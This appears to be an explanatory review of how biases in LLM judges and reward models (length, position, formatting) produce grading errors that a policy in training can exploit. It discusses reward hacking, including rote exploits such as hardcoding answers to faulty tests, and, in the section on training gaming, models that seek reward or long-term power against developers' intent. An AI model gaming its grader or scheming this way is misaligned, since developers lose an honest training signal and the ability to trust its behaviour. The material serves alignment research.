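# Biases of AI Judges and Reward Models as Exploitable Grading Errors

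## Models as graders and the errors a trained model can exploit

Developers now train language models partly on scores that other models produce. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes an answer. A *grader*, which can be a person or another model, scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of a grader's mistakes are systematic. For example, it may give extra credit for length, a confident tone or familiar phrasing. The training algorithm responds only to the score, so it can teach the policy to produce whatever the grader overrates.

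*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that a grader with eight billion parameters gave to three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The first answer, a single correct sentence, presented the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition and scored 4.48. The second replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", which made the sentence false, and scored 4.47. The third kept the false word, added a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. A policy that wrote all three answers in training would earn its largest reward for the third, even though the added phrase doesn't correct the error.

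That grader is old by the field's standards. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some graders favor longer answers while others lean toward shorter ones. Researchers still study this type of error, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same benchmark, including its hard split, where the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style.

### How a model becomes a grader

The grader in the example is a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. To build one, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. They take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The usual procedure assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another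 depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one point means that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that only gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every score would fit the data equally well.

The labels record which answer won but not why. Suppose longer answers won more often because careful writers tended to write more. Length then predicts the label, and the fitted model can use it as a shortcut even if no labeler cared about length.

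An *LLM judge* requires no such fitting, because a developer prompts an existing language model to assess an answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of the practice and described the main formats. In the pairwise format, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In the pointwise format, it receives one answer and assigns a score. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since eight answers make 28 pairs, while pointwise judging can miss small differences between answers. The developer can also put a correct solution in the prompt. A judge without one is a *reference-free judge*, and it can make mistakes even on problems it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 approved a wrong answer to an elementary math problem that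 it could solve on its own, because the answer it was grading misled it.

Many developers now add a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt in medicine or science has its own checklist of criteria, which a judge uses to estimate the reward. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which the judge gives feedback on each criterion separately and fixed weights combine the results. Rubrics are attractive because, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they extend reinforcement learning to tasks for which no program can check the answer. A rubric narrows the judge's discretion, but a model still decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

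A grader can reason in text like a judge and also be trained for grading like a reward model, so the two categories overlap. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the Compass team at the e-commerce company Shopee trained a reasoning model to compare two answers and output "A", "B" or "tie". When a reference answer existed, the policy earned a reward of 1 if the grader rated its output at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

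### How a score changes the policy

Training uses the score in much the same way whatever its source. The policy samples answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the better-scoring answers and lowers that of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's score with those of the other answers in the same group. The standard version subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

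The three answers about the cat show how this can magnify a small error. If they formed one group, the short correct answer would come out at about −0.65, the short wrong answer at −0.76 and the long wrong answer at +1.41, so the update would push the correct answer down. The correct answer originally scored only 0.18 points below the long wrong one, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the original scale. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the general point that an optimization loop can amplify even slight systematic biases in a judge.

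In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers usually start by fine-tuning a pretrained model on good example answers. They then ask people which of two model outputs they prefer, fit a reward model to these preferences, and train the policy against it. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces the human preferences with a language model's. In Constitutional AI, an influential early version, an AI evaluator chose between two answers, and developers could use its choices to train a reward model or to optimize the policy directly. In other versions, an LLM judge scores the policy's answers during training.

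In RLHF, a reward model generally grades the policy's answers during reinforcement learning in place of people. The reward model is trained to imitate human labelers, so its grades contain the labelers' errors plus any it added in learning to imitate them.

Both methods commonly include a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The algorithm compares the policy with a reference model, typically the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, and subtracts more from the reward the further the policy has drifted. This lowers the reward for answers that score well but that the reference model would almost never have written. Developers add the penalty because the grader is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from.

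A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move from its starting point, so it does much less to prevent the policy from exploiting grading errors close to that point. The long answer about the cat is ordinary text, and a policy could move toward answers like it with only a small penalty.

Liu, Shi and Sun explain why a reward model that predicts held-out preferences well on average can still be a bad training target. Optimization pushes the policy toward the particular answers that the reward model overrates. As the policy changes, it also produces kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the preference data. With enough training, the score can rise while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

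### Divergent episodes and training gaming

An *episode* is the stretch of behavior to which a reward applies. For a chatbot, that is often one prompt, one answer and one score. An episode is *divergent* if the answer that best serves the developers' intent is not the one the grader scores highest. The cat prompt would be a divergent episode for a policy able to write all three answers.

Divergent episodes teach a model to give worse answers. They also matter to the theory of *scheming*, the possibility that an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. *Training gaming* connects the two. It means choosing outputs because they will score well in training, whatever the developers intended. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra called this "playing the training game" in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*. A model that does this tries to look good to its developers and knowingly disregards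 their intent when it conflicts with looking good.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith says a model is gaming training if it understands the process that trains it and aims at some part of that process, such as a high rating from the reward model. He compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than for good widgets. Some engineers might like good reviews for their own sake, while others want the raise that follows. A schemer is like the second group, but it wants power instead of a raise. In the most prominent version of this account, a schemer seeks reward because it expects a high score to keep training from modifying its goals, so that it can pursue them later. Carlsmith treats it as an open hypothesis that high scores would protect those goals, since training might keep changing them anyway.

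Under this definition, a model can game its training without ever giving a bad answer. A model that aims at the score is gaming even on episodes where the highest-scoring answer is exactly what the developers want. On those episodes, a policy that tries to score well and one that tries to serve the developers' intent give the same answer and get the same reward, so the reward does not favor either. Carlsmith gives a simpler example, in which a developer trains a model to collect gold coins in a world where coins are the only round gold things. A model that seeks round gold things in general also gets full reward.

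When the honest and gaming policies act differently in an episode, the gaming policy earns more reward. Cotra concludes that straightforward honesty can at best tie with training gaming, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could realize that dishonesty would earn more reward. A few such situations are enough to make gaming the better strategy overall. Even if the two strategies tie exactly, the model could develop either one.

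The *behavioral selection model* restates the argument in terms of cause and effect. It treats a trained AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning internal computations that influence its actions. The patterns that do well are those that cause behavior that leads training to strengthen them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists three families of motives that do well by this test. Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. Schemers want something that selection would make possible, such as long-term power. Kludges are bundles of narrower drives and habits that together earn high reward. All three can produce nearly the same behavior in training and very different behavior afterwards. The motive that the developers intended does as well only if the grader rewards what they intended, and each episode where the grader rewards something else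 puts that motive at a disadvantage.

The intended motive is at a disadvantage here, but training gaming is not the only alternative that benefits. A policy with a simple habit of writing long answers would also have earned the higher reward on the cat prompt, without considering graders. Training might even change the policy's beliefs about its developers, so that it still sincerely tries to do what they want but now thinks they want long answers. A divergent episode is therefore evidence that the intended motive won't survive unchanged, but much weaker evidence about what will replace it.

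A policy's behavior depends on what it learned in pretraining as well as on reward, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy tries. Many models probably finish training without attempting some exploit that would have increased their reward. Cotra also reports a more hopeful argument, that honesty may be an especially natural or simple strategy for training to find, but considers it risky to count on training to keep favoring a strategy that predictably receives less reward than an obvious alternative.

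### Reinforced errors and anticipated errors

A grading error can shape a policy in two ways, and each requires different evidence. In the simpler one, the policy has no information about the grader. If the grader favors length, answers that happen to be longer score better, and training makes longer answers more common. The speed of this change depends on how often the policy already produces the flawed pattern and how often the grader accepts it, so an error has no effect if the policy never produces the pattern.

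In the other, the policy predicts which answer will score well and writes it. Cotra compares such a model to an English major who knows how a professor's political biases affect essay grades, and so doesn't need to submit a hundred essays to see which ones get an A. The policy could also exploit an error the first time it encountered one, or adapt when developers replaced the grader, whereas a habit would persist until new rewards trained it out. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra argues that a more varied pool of human evaluators would not remove the incentive to exploit graders' errors, because a capable model could look for cues about who was grading each episode and fall back on tactics such as flattery that work on nearly everyone.

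A Redwood Research post distinguishes rote exploits, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty software test, from motives that aim at reward or selection. It suggests that rote exploits are probably less dangerous because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances. A rise in score during training is not enough to show which of the two a model has learned.

Either process could run faster when the policy and the grader come from the same *model family*, meaning models from one developer that share a pretrained base, an architecture or much of their training data. Such a policy may already write in the style its judge overrates, or make mistakes that the judge shares and so fails to catch, and training could reinforce these habits from the start. A policy that anticipates its grader might also benefit, because it could use its own assessment of an answer to predict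 the judge's. But shared origin may matter little, since any policy can learn to write longer answers, and enough training might uncover an unrelated grader's errors just as thoroughly.

Even if shared origin makes a grader's errors easier for a policy to exploit, AI feedback may not be worse than human feedback. An AI grader often shares an origin with the policy and a person never does, but errors that one policy exploits easily aren't necessarily common, and human graders make many errors too. Cotra's original examples concern people, who may reward flattery or mark down true statements they don't believe. There are therefore two questions to settle: whether shared origin makes a grader's errors easier to exploit, and whether this causes AI feedback to create more divergent episodes than human feedback does.

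## When a grading error changes which answer is rewarded

A grader can misjudge the quality of two answers and still put the better one first. To see which errors change the ranking, it helps to split a score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an LLM judge's score in terms of true quality, bias and noise. True quality is how well the answer serves the developers' intent. Bias is the part of the error that depends on some feature of the answer, such as its length or self-praise, so it recurs whenever the feature does. Noise is the part of the error that follows no pattern.

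Suppose a policy can answer a prompt plainly or add a flourish that the grader overrates by *b* points, and ignore noise for now. The plain answer's true lead is its quality minus the quality of the answer with the flourish. If the lead is negative, the answer with the flourish is better, and the bias only increases its scoring advantage. If the lead is larger than *b*, the plain answer wins despite the bias. The episode is divergent only if the lead is between zero and *b*, because the plain answer is then better but scores lower.

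Now let the lead vary from prompt to prompt, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the flourish is truly better on 31 percent of prompts. A bias of 0.5 makes 19 percent of prompts divergent, and a bias of 1 makes 38 percent divergent. The same biases do less damage if the plain answer is usually far ahead:

| Bias | Divergent prompts if the lead averages 0.5 | Divergent prompts if the lead averages 2 |
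|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 4% |
| 1 | 38% | 14% |
| 2 | 62% | 48% |

These percentages don't measure how much extra reward a policy gets by exploiting the bias. A policy that always picks the higher-scoring answer gets the same reward as one that always picks the truly better answer, except on divergent prompts, where its reward is higher by *b* minus the lead. When the lead averages 0.5, the difference averaged over all prompts is about 0.05 points for a bias of 0.5 and 0.19 points for a bias of 1. Doubling the bias doubles the share of divergent prompts but roughly quadruples the extra reward, because the average gain per divergent prompt also increases.

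With a bias of 0.5, always adding the flourish earns exactly the same average reward as always answering plainly. A small bias therefore mostly benefits a policy that can identify which prompts are close calls.

### Predictable error and noise

Noise also causes misrankings. If the example has no bias but the gap between the two scores has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the grader wrongly puts the plain answer second on 14 percent of prompts and wrongly puts it first on another 9 percent. Over many gradings the noise averages out, and the mean gap between the scores equals the mean true lead.

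Training can reinforce an answer because the grader happened to overrate it. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers and the grader's errors follow a standard normal distribution. The top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.42 points on average, which is the expected maximum of eight draws from that distribution. The features of that answer will earn extra points again if the error came from bias, but not if it was random noise.

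A policy that can forecast the grader's errors can choose answers that are likely to be overrated. Suppose it writes eight equally good drafts and submits the one with the highest forecast error. That forecast is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the forecasts correlate at *r* with the actual errors, and the errors have a standard deviation of one point, the policy gains about 1.42*r* points on average, or 0.43 at *r* = 0.3 and 0.85 at *r* = 0.6. Doubling *r* doubles the gain, whereas going from four drafts to eight raises the multiplier only from 1.03 to 1.42. If the errors are pure noise, *r* is zero and the policy gains nothing on average.

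In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for graders that only accept or reject answers. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the content of the answer. If a grader randomly rejects 20 percent of correct answers and accepts 20 percent of wrong ones, correct answers earn the reward 80 percent of the time and wrong answers 20 percent. The average reward gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6. In general, the gap is one minus the sum of the two error rates. As long as it stays positive, training should still favor correct answers, though more slowly.

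The evidence mostly supports this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one of them, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, even though the simple formula predicts only slower learning.

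Systematic errors can do far more harm. Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except for errors they deliberately added. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and mostly kept its correct reasoning, but once nearly every answer earned the reward, it had little left to learn from. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy leveled off at 64 percent, compared with 86 percent under the perfect checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

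The trigger "Certainly" barely lowers an answer's true quality, while the behavior that came with "python" replaced the calculation. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger. Triggers that were common at the start tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive.

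The initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. When it accepted them on only one side, fewer wrong answers could pass, but training went worse, probably because the checker now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. This conclusion is well supported, but only in a narrow range of settings. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

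### Exposure

Suppose the policy writes *N* responses in each training step and a share *p* of them, called its propensity, contains some flawed pattern. The step then yields about *N* × *p* flawed responses. The grader accepts a fraction of these equal to its false-positive rate for that pattern, so:

rewarded bad outputs per step ≈ *N* × propensity × false-positive rate

The product of the last two terms is the pattern's *exposure*. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of responses and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 2.6 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.1 percent of responses and fools the judge 90 percent of the time is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. The second pattern would look like the worse flaw in an audit of the judge alone, but training would reinforce the first about eleven times as often.

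A model's propensity to give answers that fool its judge can be very low. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, looked for 14 kinds of answer known to fool judges, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They found only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses from a small Qwen model. Even if a judge accepted every one, a training run with 256 responses per step would reward such an answer only about once in 36 steps. When they trained this model without first teaching it the patterns, it exploited none of them within 300 steps. When they first taught it the patterns at different rates, exposure predicted which pattern it would exploit first.

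Wang and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a chosen feature, such as a particular format or a phrase of blessing. In two of their eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy never exploited the bonus. They suspect the feature was too rare in those datasets for the policy to discover it in the time available.

Exposure counts rewards, but under an algorithm such as GRPO the value of a reward depends on the scores of the other answers in the group. A trick gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's usual answers. A trick that the judge accepts half the time therefore gains on hard prompts, where the judge accepts 20 percent of the usual answers, but loses on easy prompts, where it accepts 65 percent.

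Exposure also changes during training, since each reward makes the pattern more common. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze where perfect optimization could lead. The best possible policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* raised to the power of score/λ, then rescales the results, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer is truly 0.5 points worse than its rival but receives a bonus of 1, so it scores 0.5 points higher. Its odds against the rival rise by a factor of 2.7 if λ is 0.5, and by a factor of 148 if λ is 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore make a rare flaw common, though an answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero.

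### How a shared origin could raise divergence

Using a policy and a grader from the same model family might make divergent episodes more common in three ways, each of which raises a different quantity in these formulas.

The policy may already write what the grader overrates, which raises its propensity. Lyu and colleagues note that propensity and acceptance can rise together when a judge accepts a format that the policy favors. However, a bonus that applies equally to all of the policy's answers doesn't change how they rank against one another. If a judge adds one point to every answer from a related model, the point cancels out when training compares only those answers. In such training, self-preference creates divergent episodes only if it favors some of the policy's answers over others. A uniform bonus could still distort rewards when the grader compares the policy's answer with one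 from another source.

A related grader may also miss the mistakes that the policy makes, which raises the false-positive rate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covered 37 models and nine benchmarks, and had models check solutions written by themselves, by others in their family and by models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and models in their family, but slightly fewer from unrelated models. The more similar the solver's and checker's answers were, the less the checking helped.

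Strong reasoning models gain little from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the models already look for errors as they write, so the mistakes that remain are ones they missed the first time. The study measured checking on finished answers and doesn't show whether training would make these mistakes more common.

High acceptance could also mean that a grader is lenient with everyone. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, separates the two explanations by having every model grade wrong answers from all the models, including itself, without knowing who wrote them. The study then tests whether a grader accepts its own mistakes more often than would be expected from how lenient it is and how convincing its mistakes are in general.

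A missed mistake doesn't always produce a wrong ranking. If a judge accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, the two tie, and the policy has no incentive to prefer the wrong one. The damage is greater when a reference-free judge makes the same mistake as the policy, because it may then reject the correct answer. A judge can limit this risk by solving the problem first and accepting only answers that match its own, since it can then wrongly accept an answer only where it has made the same mistake.

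Finally, the policy may be better at predicting a related grader's errors, which raises *r*. If grading its own drafts doubled *r* from 0.3 to 0.6, the gain from choosing among eight drafts would also double. A policy could predict scores well just by recognizing good answers, but *r* measures only how well it predicts the grader's error. A policy might also choose an overrated draft because it makes the same mistake as its grader about the draft's quality, which would earn the same reward but would not be training gaming.

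### The case for a related grader

A related grader might instead interpret the policy's outputs better and make smaller errors. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. Reward models that matched the policy's lineage and training prompts gave good results even when they were only moderately accurate. Those built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy, including some with top scores on the accuracy benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend a reward model of the same lineage as the policy.

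This is evidence against assuming that an unrelated grader is safer, but the comparison covers a narrow range of relationships. One of the mismatched starting models was Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares its pretrained base with Tulu 3, so the study partly compares closely related models with more distantly related ones. It also measured the trained policy's performance on benchmarks, where a poor result could mean either that the policy exploited the reward model's errors or that the scores gave it little useful guidance.

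*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more readily recognized correct work when it was their own. Gemini was also worst at finding errors in its own work. A better understanding of its own work would explain Gemini's first result but not its second, while leniency toward that work would explain both.

The two effects could offset each other. In the forecasting formula, the policy's gain is 1.42 × *r* × the standard deviation of the grader's errors. An unrelated grader with an *r* of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 gives the policy a gain of 0.43. A related grader with an *r* of 0.6 gives the same gain if its errors are half as large. In this example, shared origin increases the gain only if the related grader's errors are more than half the size of the unrelated grader's.

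### Averaging several graders

Developers sometimes average the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors will cancel. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove when this works for reward models that are independent draws from one source, such as repeated training runs with different random seeds. As the number of models *n* grows, the true quality of a policy trained on their average score approaches what it would be if the policy were trained on the source's expected score, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Averaging therefore eventually gives the ideal result if the expected score equals true quality, but if every run tends to overrate long answers, training converges on the policy that this shared bias favors.

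Suppose each reward model overrates long answers by 0.5 points and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 16 models reduces that standard deviation to 0.25, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the half-point bonus for length remains. The theorem concerns an ideally optimized policy, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles.

Measurements suggest that LLM judges share a large part of their error. If the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, then *n* judges provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) judges with independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, whereas independent errors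 would have produced almost no such cases.

Choosing judges from different model families helps only partly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model, so extra votes added almost no information. But mixing families did not make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

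Averaging graders' scores also doesn't reduce what a policy gains by predicting the error they share. Suppose each grader's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.6 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.8, which together give a standard deviation of 1. A policy that predicts the shared part perfectly and the individual part not at all has an *r* of 0.6, and gains 0.85 points by choosing among eight drafts. Averaging very many such graders removes the individual part, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.6 but raises *r* to 1, so the policy still gains 0.85 points.

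## Audits of length, position and style bias

Researchers measure a grader's biases by having it compare two answers, then changing one feature of an answer while keeping its content the same, and having it compare them again. If the verdict changes, the edit probably caused it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this audit for twelve biases. To test for a preference for length, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer without adding information. They also repeated comparisons without any edit, because LLM judges sometimes change their verdict on an identical prompt. On factual questions, six judges repeated their verdicts 97 to 99.9 percent of the time without an edit, and 88 to 98 percent of the time after the lengthening.

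Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. A model that adds jargon may also drop a useful detail. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had a model rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite it again to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting were present in both.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Adding a feature to the lower-scoring answer must raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer must lower that one's. When GPT-4o proposed features to explain the choices of three reward models, 46 to 50 percent of the features raised the score when added, but only 35 to 38 percent passed both parts of the test. He and colleagues also point out that an audit with a fixed list of features can miss preferences that nobody thought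 to list.

A grader can be wrong without being biased, for example by accepting 7 as the square root of 36. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to count only the mistakes that an irrelevant feature causes. They start from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, then weaken the feature in the preferred answer and add it to the other. A strong model checks that the preferred answer is still better. They then measure the share of a grader's correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit.

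That share depends on the test pairs as well as the grader. A grader looks more biased when the answers are close in quality. Ye and colleagues found larger effects on preference data, where the answers tend to be similar, than on factual questions, but they tested different biases on the two kinds of data.

An audit shows how a grader responds to answers the auditor chose. It doesn't measure how often a policy writes such answers, which is the other factor in exposure. It also doesn't measure how the grader will score unfamiliar answers that a policy may write after a lot of training.

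### Length

Length bias became well known through AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prompt could change the result. The baseline model, itself a version of GPT-4 Turbo, won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible.

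They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how difficult the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. After the correction, the win rate under the same prompts ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Openly released models that had gone through RLHF dropped the most places in the benchmark's ranking, which fits the hypothesis that they had exploited the judge's preference for length.

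Not all of the original swing was bias, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also describes a weakness in the correction, which is that the regression needs both short and long answers from each model. If a model always writes at length, the regression can't reliably separate the effect of length from that of quality.

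Mathematics makes it easier to hold correctness fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each problem they had a small Llama model write 100 solutions, and from these they took one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, about 171 and 184 words on average. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be more verbose, at about 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often in both versions. None of the five did:

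| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is concise | Accuracy when it is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model, the oldest, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length. Its 83.7 percent reflects a preference for long answers, and it would presumably have favored a long wrong solution just as much. The four newer models instead favor short answers. Their developers trained them on data curated to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A policy trained against one of these models could get a higher reward by leaving out explanation, even if its answers were correct somewhat less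 often.

The same grader can penalize length on some prompts and reward it on others. The AllenAI model penalized length in math solutions, but Zhou and colleagues also tested it on general prompts, where it favored longer answers. When they shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, 38.2 percent of the model's correct verdicts became wrong. Some of those verdicts may have changed because the better answers lost content when shortened, despite the check on quality. Still, a single number for a grader's length bias can be misleading, and a policy might learn to be terse on some topics and wordy on others.

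LLM judges vary just as much. In the same test, lengthening overturned 66 percent of correct verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30.5 percent by o4-mini and 11.2 percent by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that produced a consistent or clear winner, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made the summarizing models revise each summary until a program confirmed that it was close to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57 percent. A longer summary can include more of the article, so the 74 percent probably reflects both a real advantage and bias.

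### Position

An LLM judge that compares two answers may favor one because of its position in the prompt. Researchers can test for this without correct labels by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. If it picks the answer in the same position both times, one of its verdicts must be wrong.

Zarei and colleagues ran this test on the summaries of equal length and didn't allow ties. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same slot twice on as few as 24 percent of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on as many as 53 percent. The favored slot was usually the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favored the second summary 3.6 times as often as the first when the article was at the end of the prompt, and the first summary 52 times as often as the second when the article was at the beginning.

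Position bias varies widely among recent judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which order affected the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 794 of them the judge chose the second answer both times. It found only 142 such pairs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a much weaker lean toward the second answer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges without a clear order preference in both test conditions. Small judges can be very inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistency rates of 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 percent for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76 percent for Llama 3 8B.

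Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which answer is better. Letting judges declare a tie and having them reflect on each criterion separately reduced order disagreements by 44 to 65 percent, which supports this idea. But the pairs that produced order effects were hardly more alike in meaning or structure than the rest. The researchers attribute this to nearly all the pairs being close paraphrases, which differed little in quality.

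For training, position bias matters less than these rates suggest, because a policy usually can't choose where its answer appears. If the order is random, a preference for the second slot helps good and bad answers equally often, so the bias mostly adds noise. Suppose a judge picks the same slot regardless of order on 53 percent of pairs and the better answer on all the others. The better answer would still win 73.5 percent of the time, so training would push toward better answers.

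Some developers compare each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference and always put the policy's answer in the same slot. If the judge favors that slot, every answer gets the same bonus. When the bonus is large enough, nearly every answer beats the reference, and the reward does little to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

Order can matter inside a rubric too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked answers once with the rubric in a fixed order and once balanced across different orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120b, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked answer changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases. The policy has no direct control over this bias either, because it doesn't write the rubric.

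Fein and colleagues studied a kind of position bias that a policy could exploit. When a prompt lists several options, a reward model may score an answer differently depending on where that option appears in the list. The model can't favor an answer for being shown first or second, because it scores one answer at a time. When the researchers moved the correct option through positions A to D, accuracy deviated by 2 to 28 percent across the positions. The DeBERTa model strongly favored the last option, while the newer models tended to favor the first over the last.

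When the policy is unsure which listed option is correct, it could learn to pick the one in the position its grader favors. This would produce a divergent episode only when a wrong option in that position outscores the correct one. The policy could do this only on prompts that list options, but it can vary length and style on almost every prompt.

### Formatting, confidence and agreement

RM-Bench tests the effects of both length and formatting. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and each wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists, which allows nine comparisons per prompt. The reward model with the best overall score, an early Skywork model, chose the correct answer 89.0 percent of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style and 74.7 percent when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the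 more elaborate style, accuracy fell to 46.6 percent overall, which is worse than guessing, and to about 30 percent on math and code.

Graders can also be biased either for or against more elaborate answers. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that the study used as a grader, scored 57.5 percent when the correct answer was more elaborate and 69.4 percent when the wrong answer was.

Formatting still biases newer reward models, but less than it did older ones. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, attractive formatting overturned 46.8 percent of correct verdicts by an older Skywork model and 20.4 percent by its successor with the same Llama base. They attribute the improvement to more preference data and better filtering. Formatting also overturned 22.1 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, twice as many as length did.

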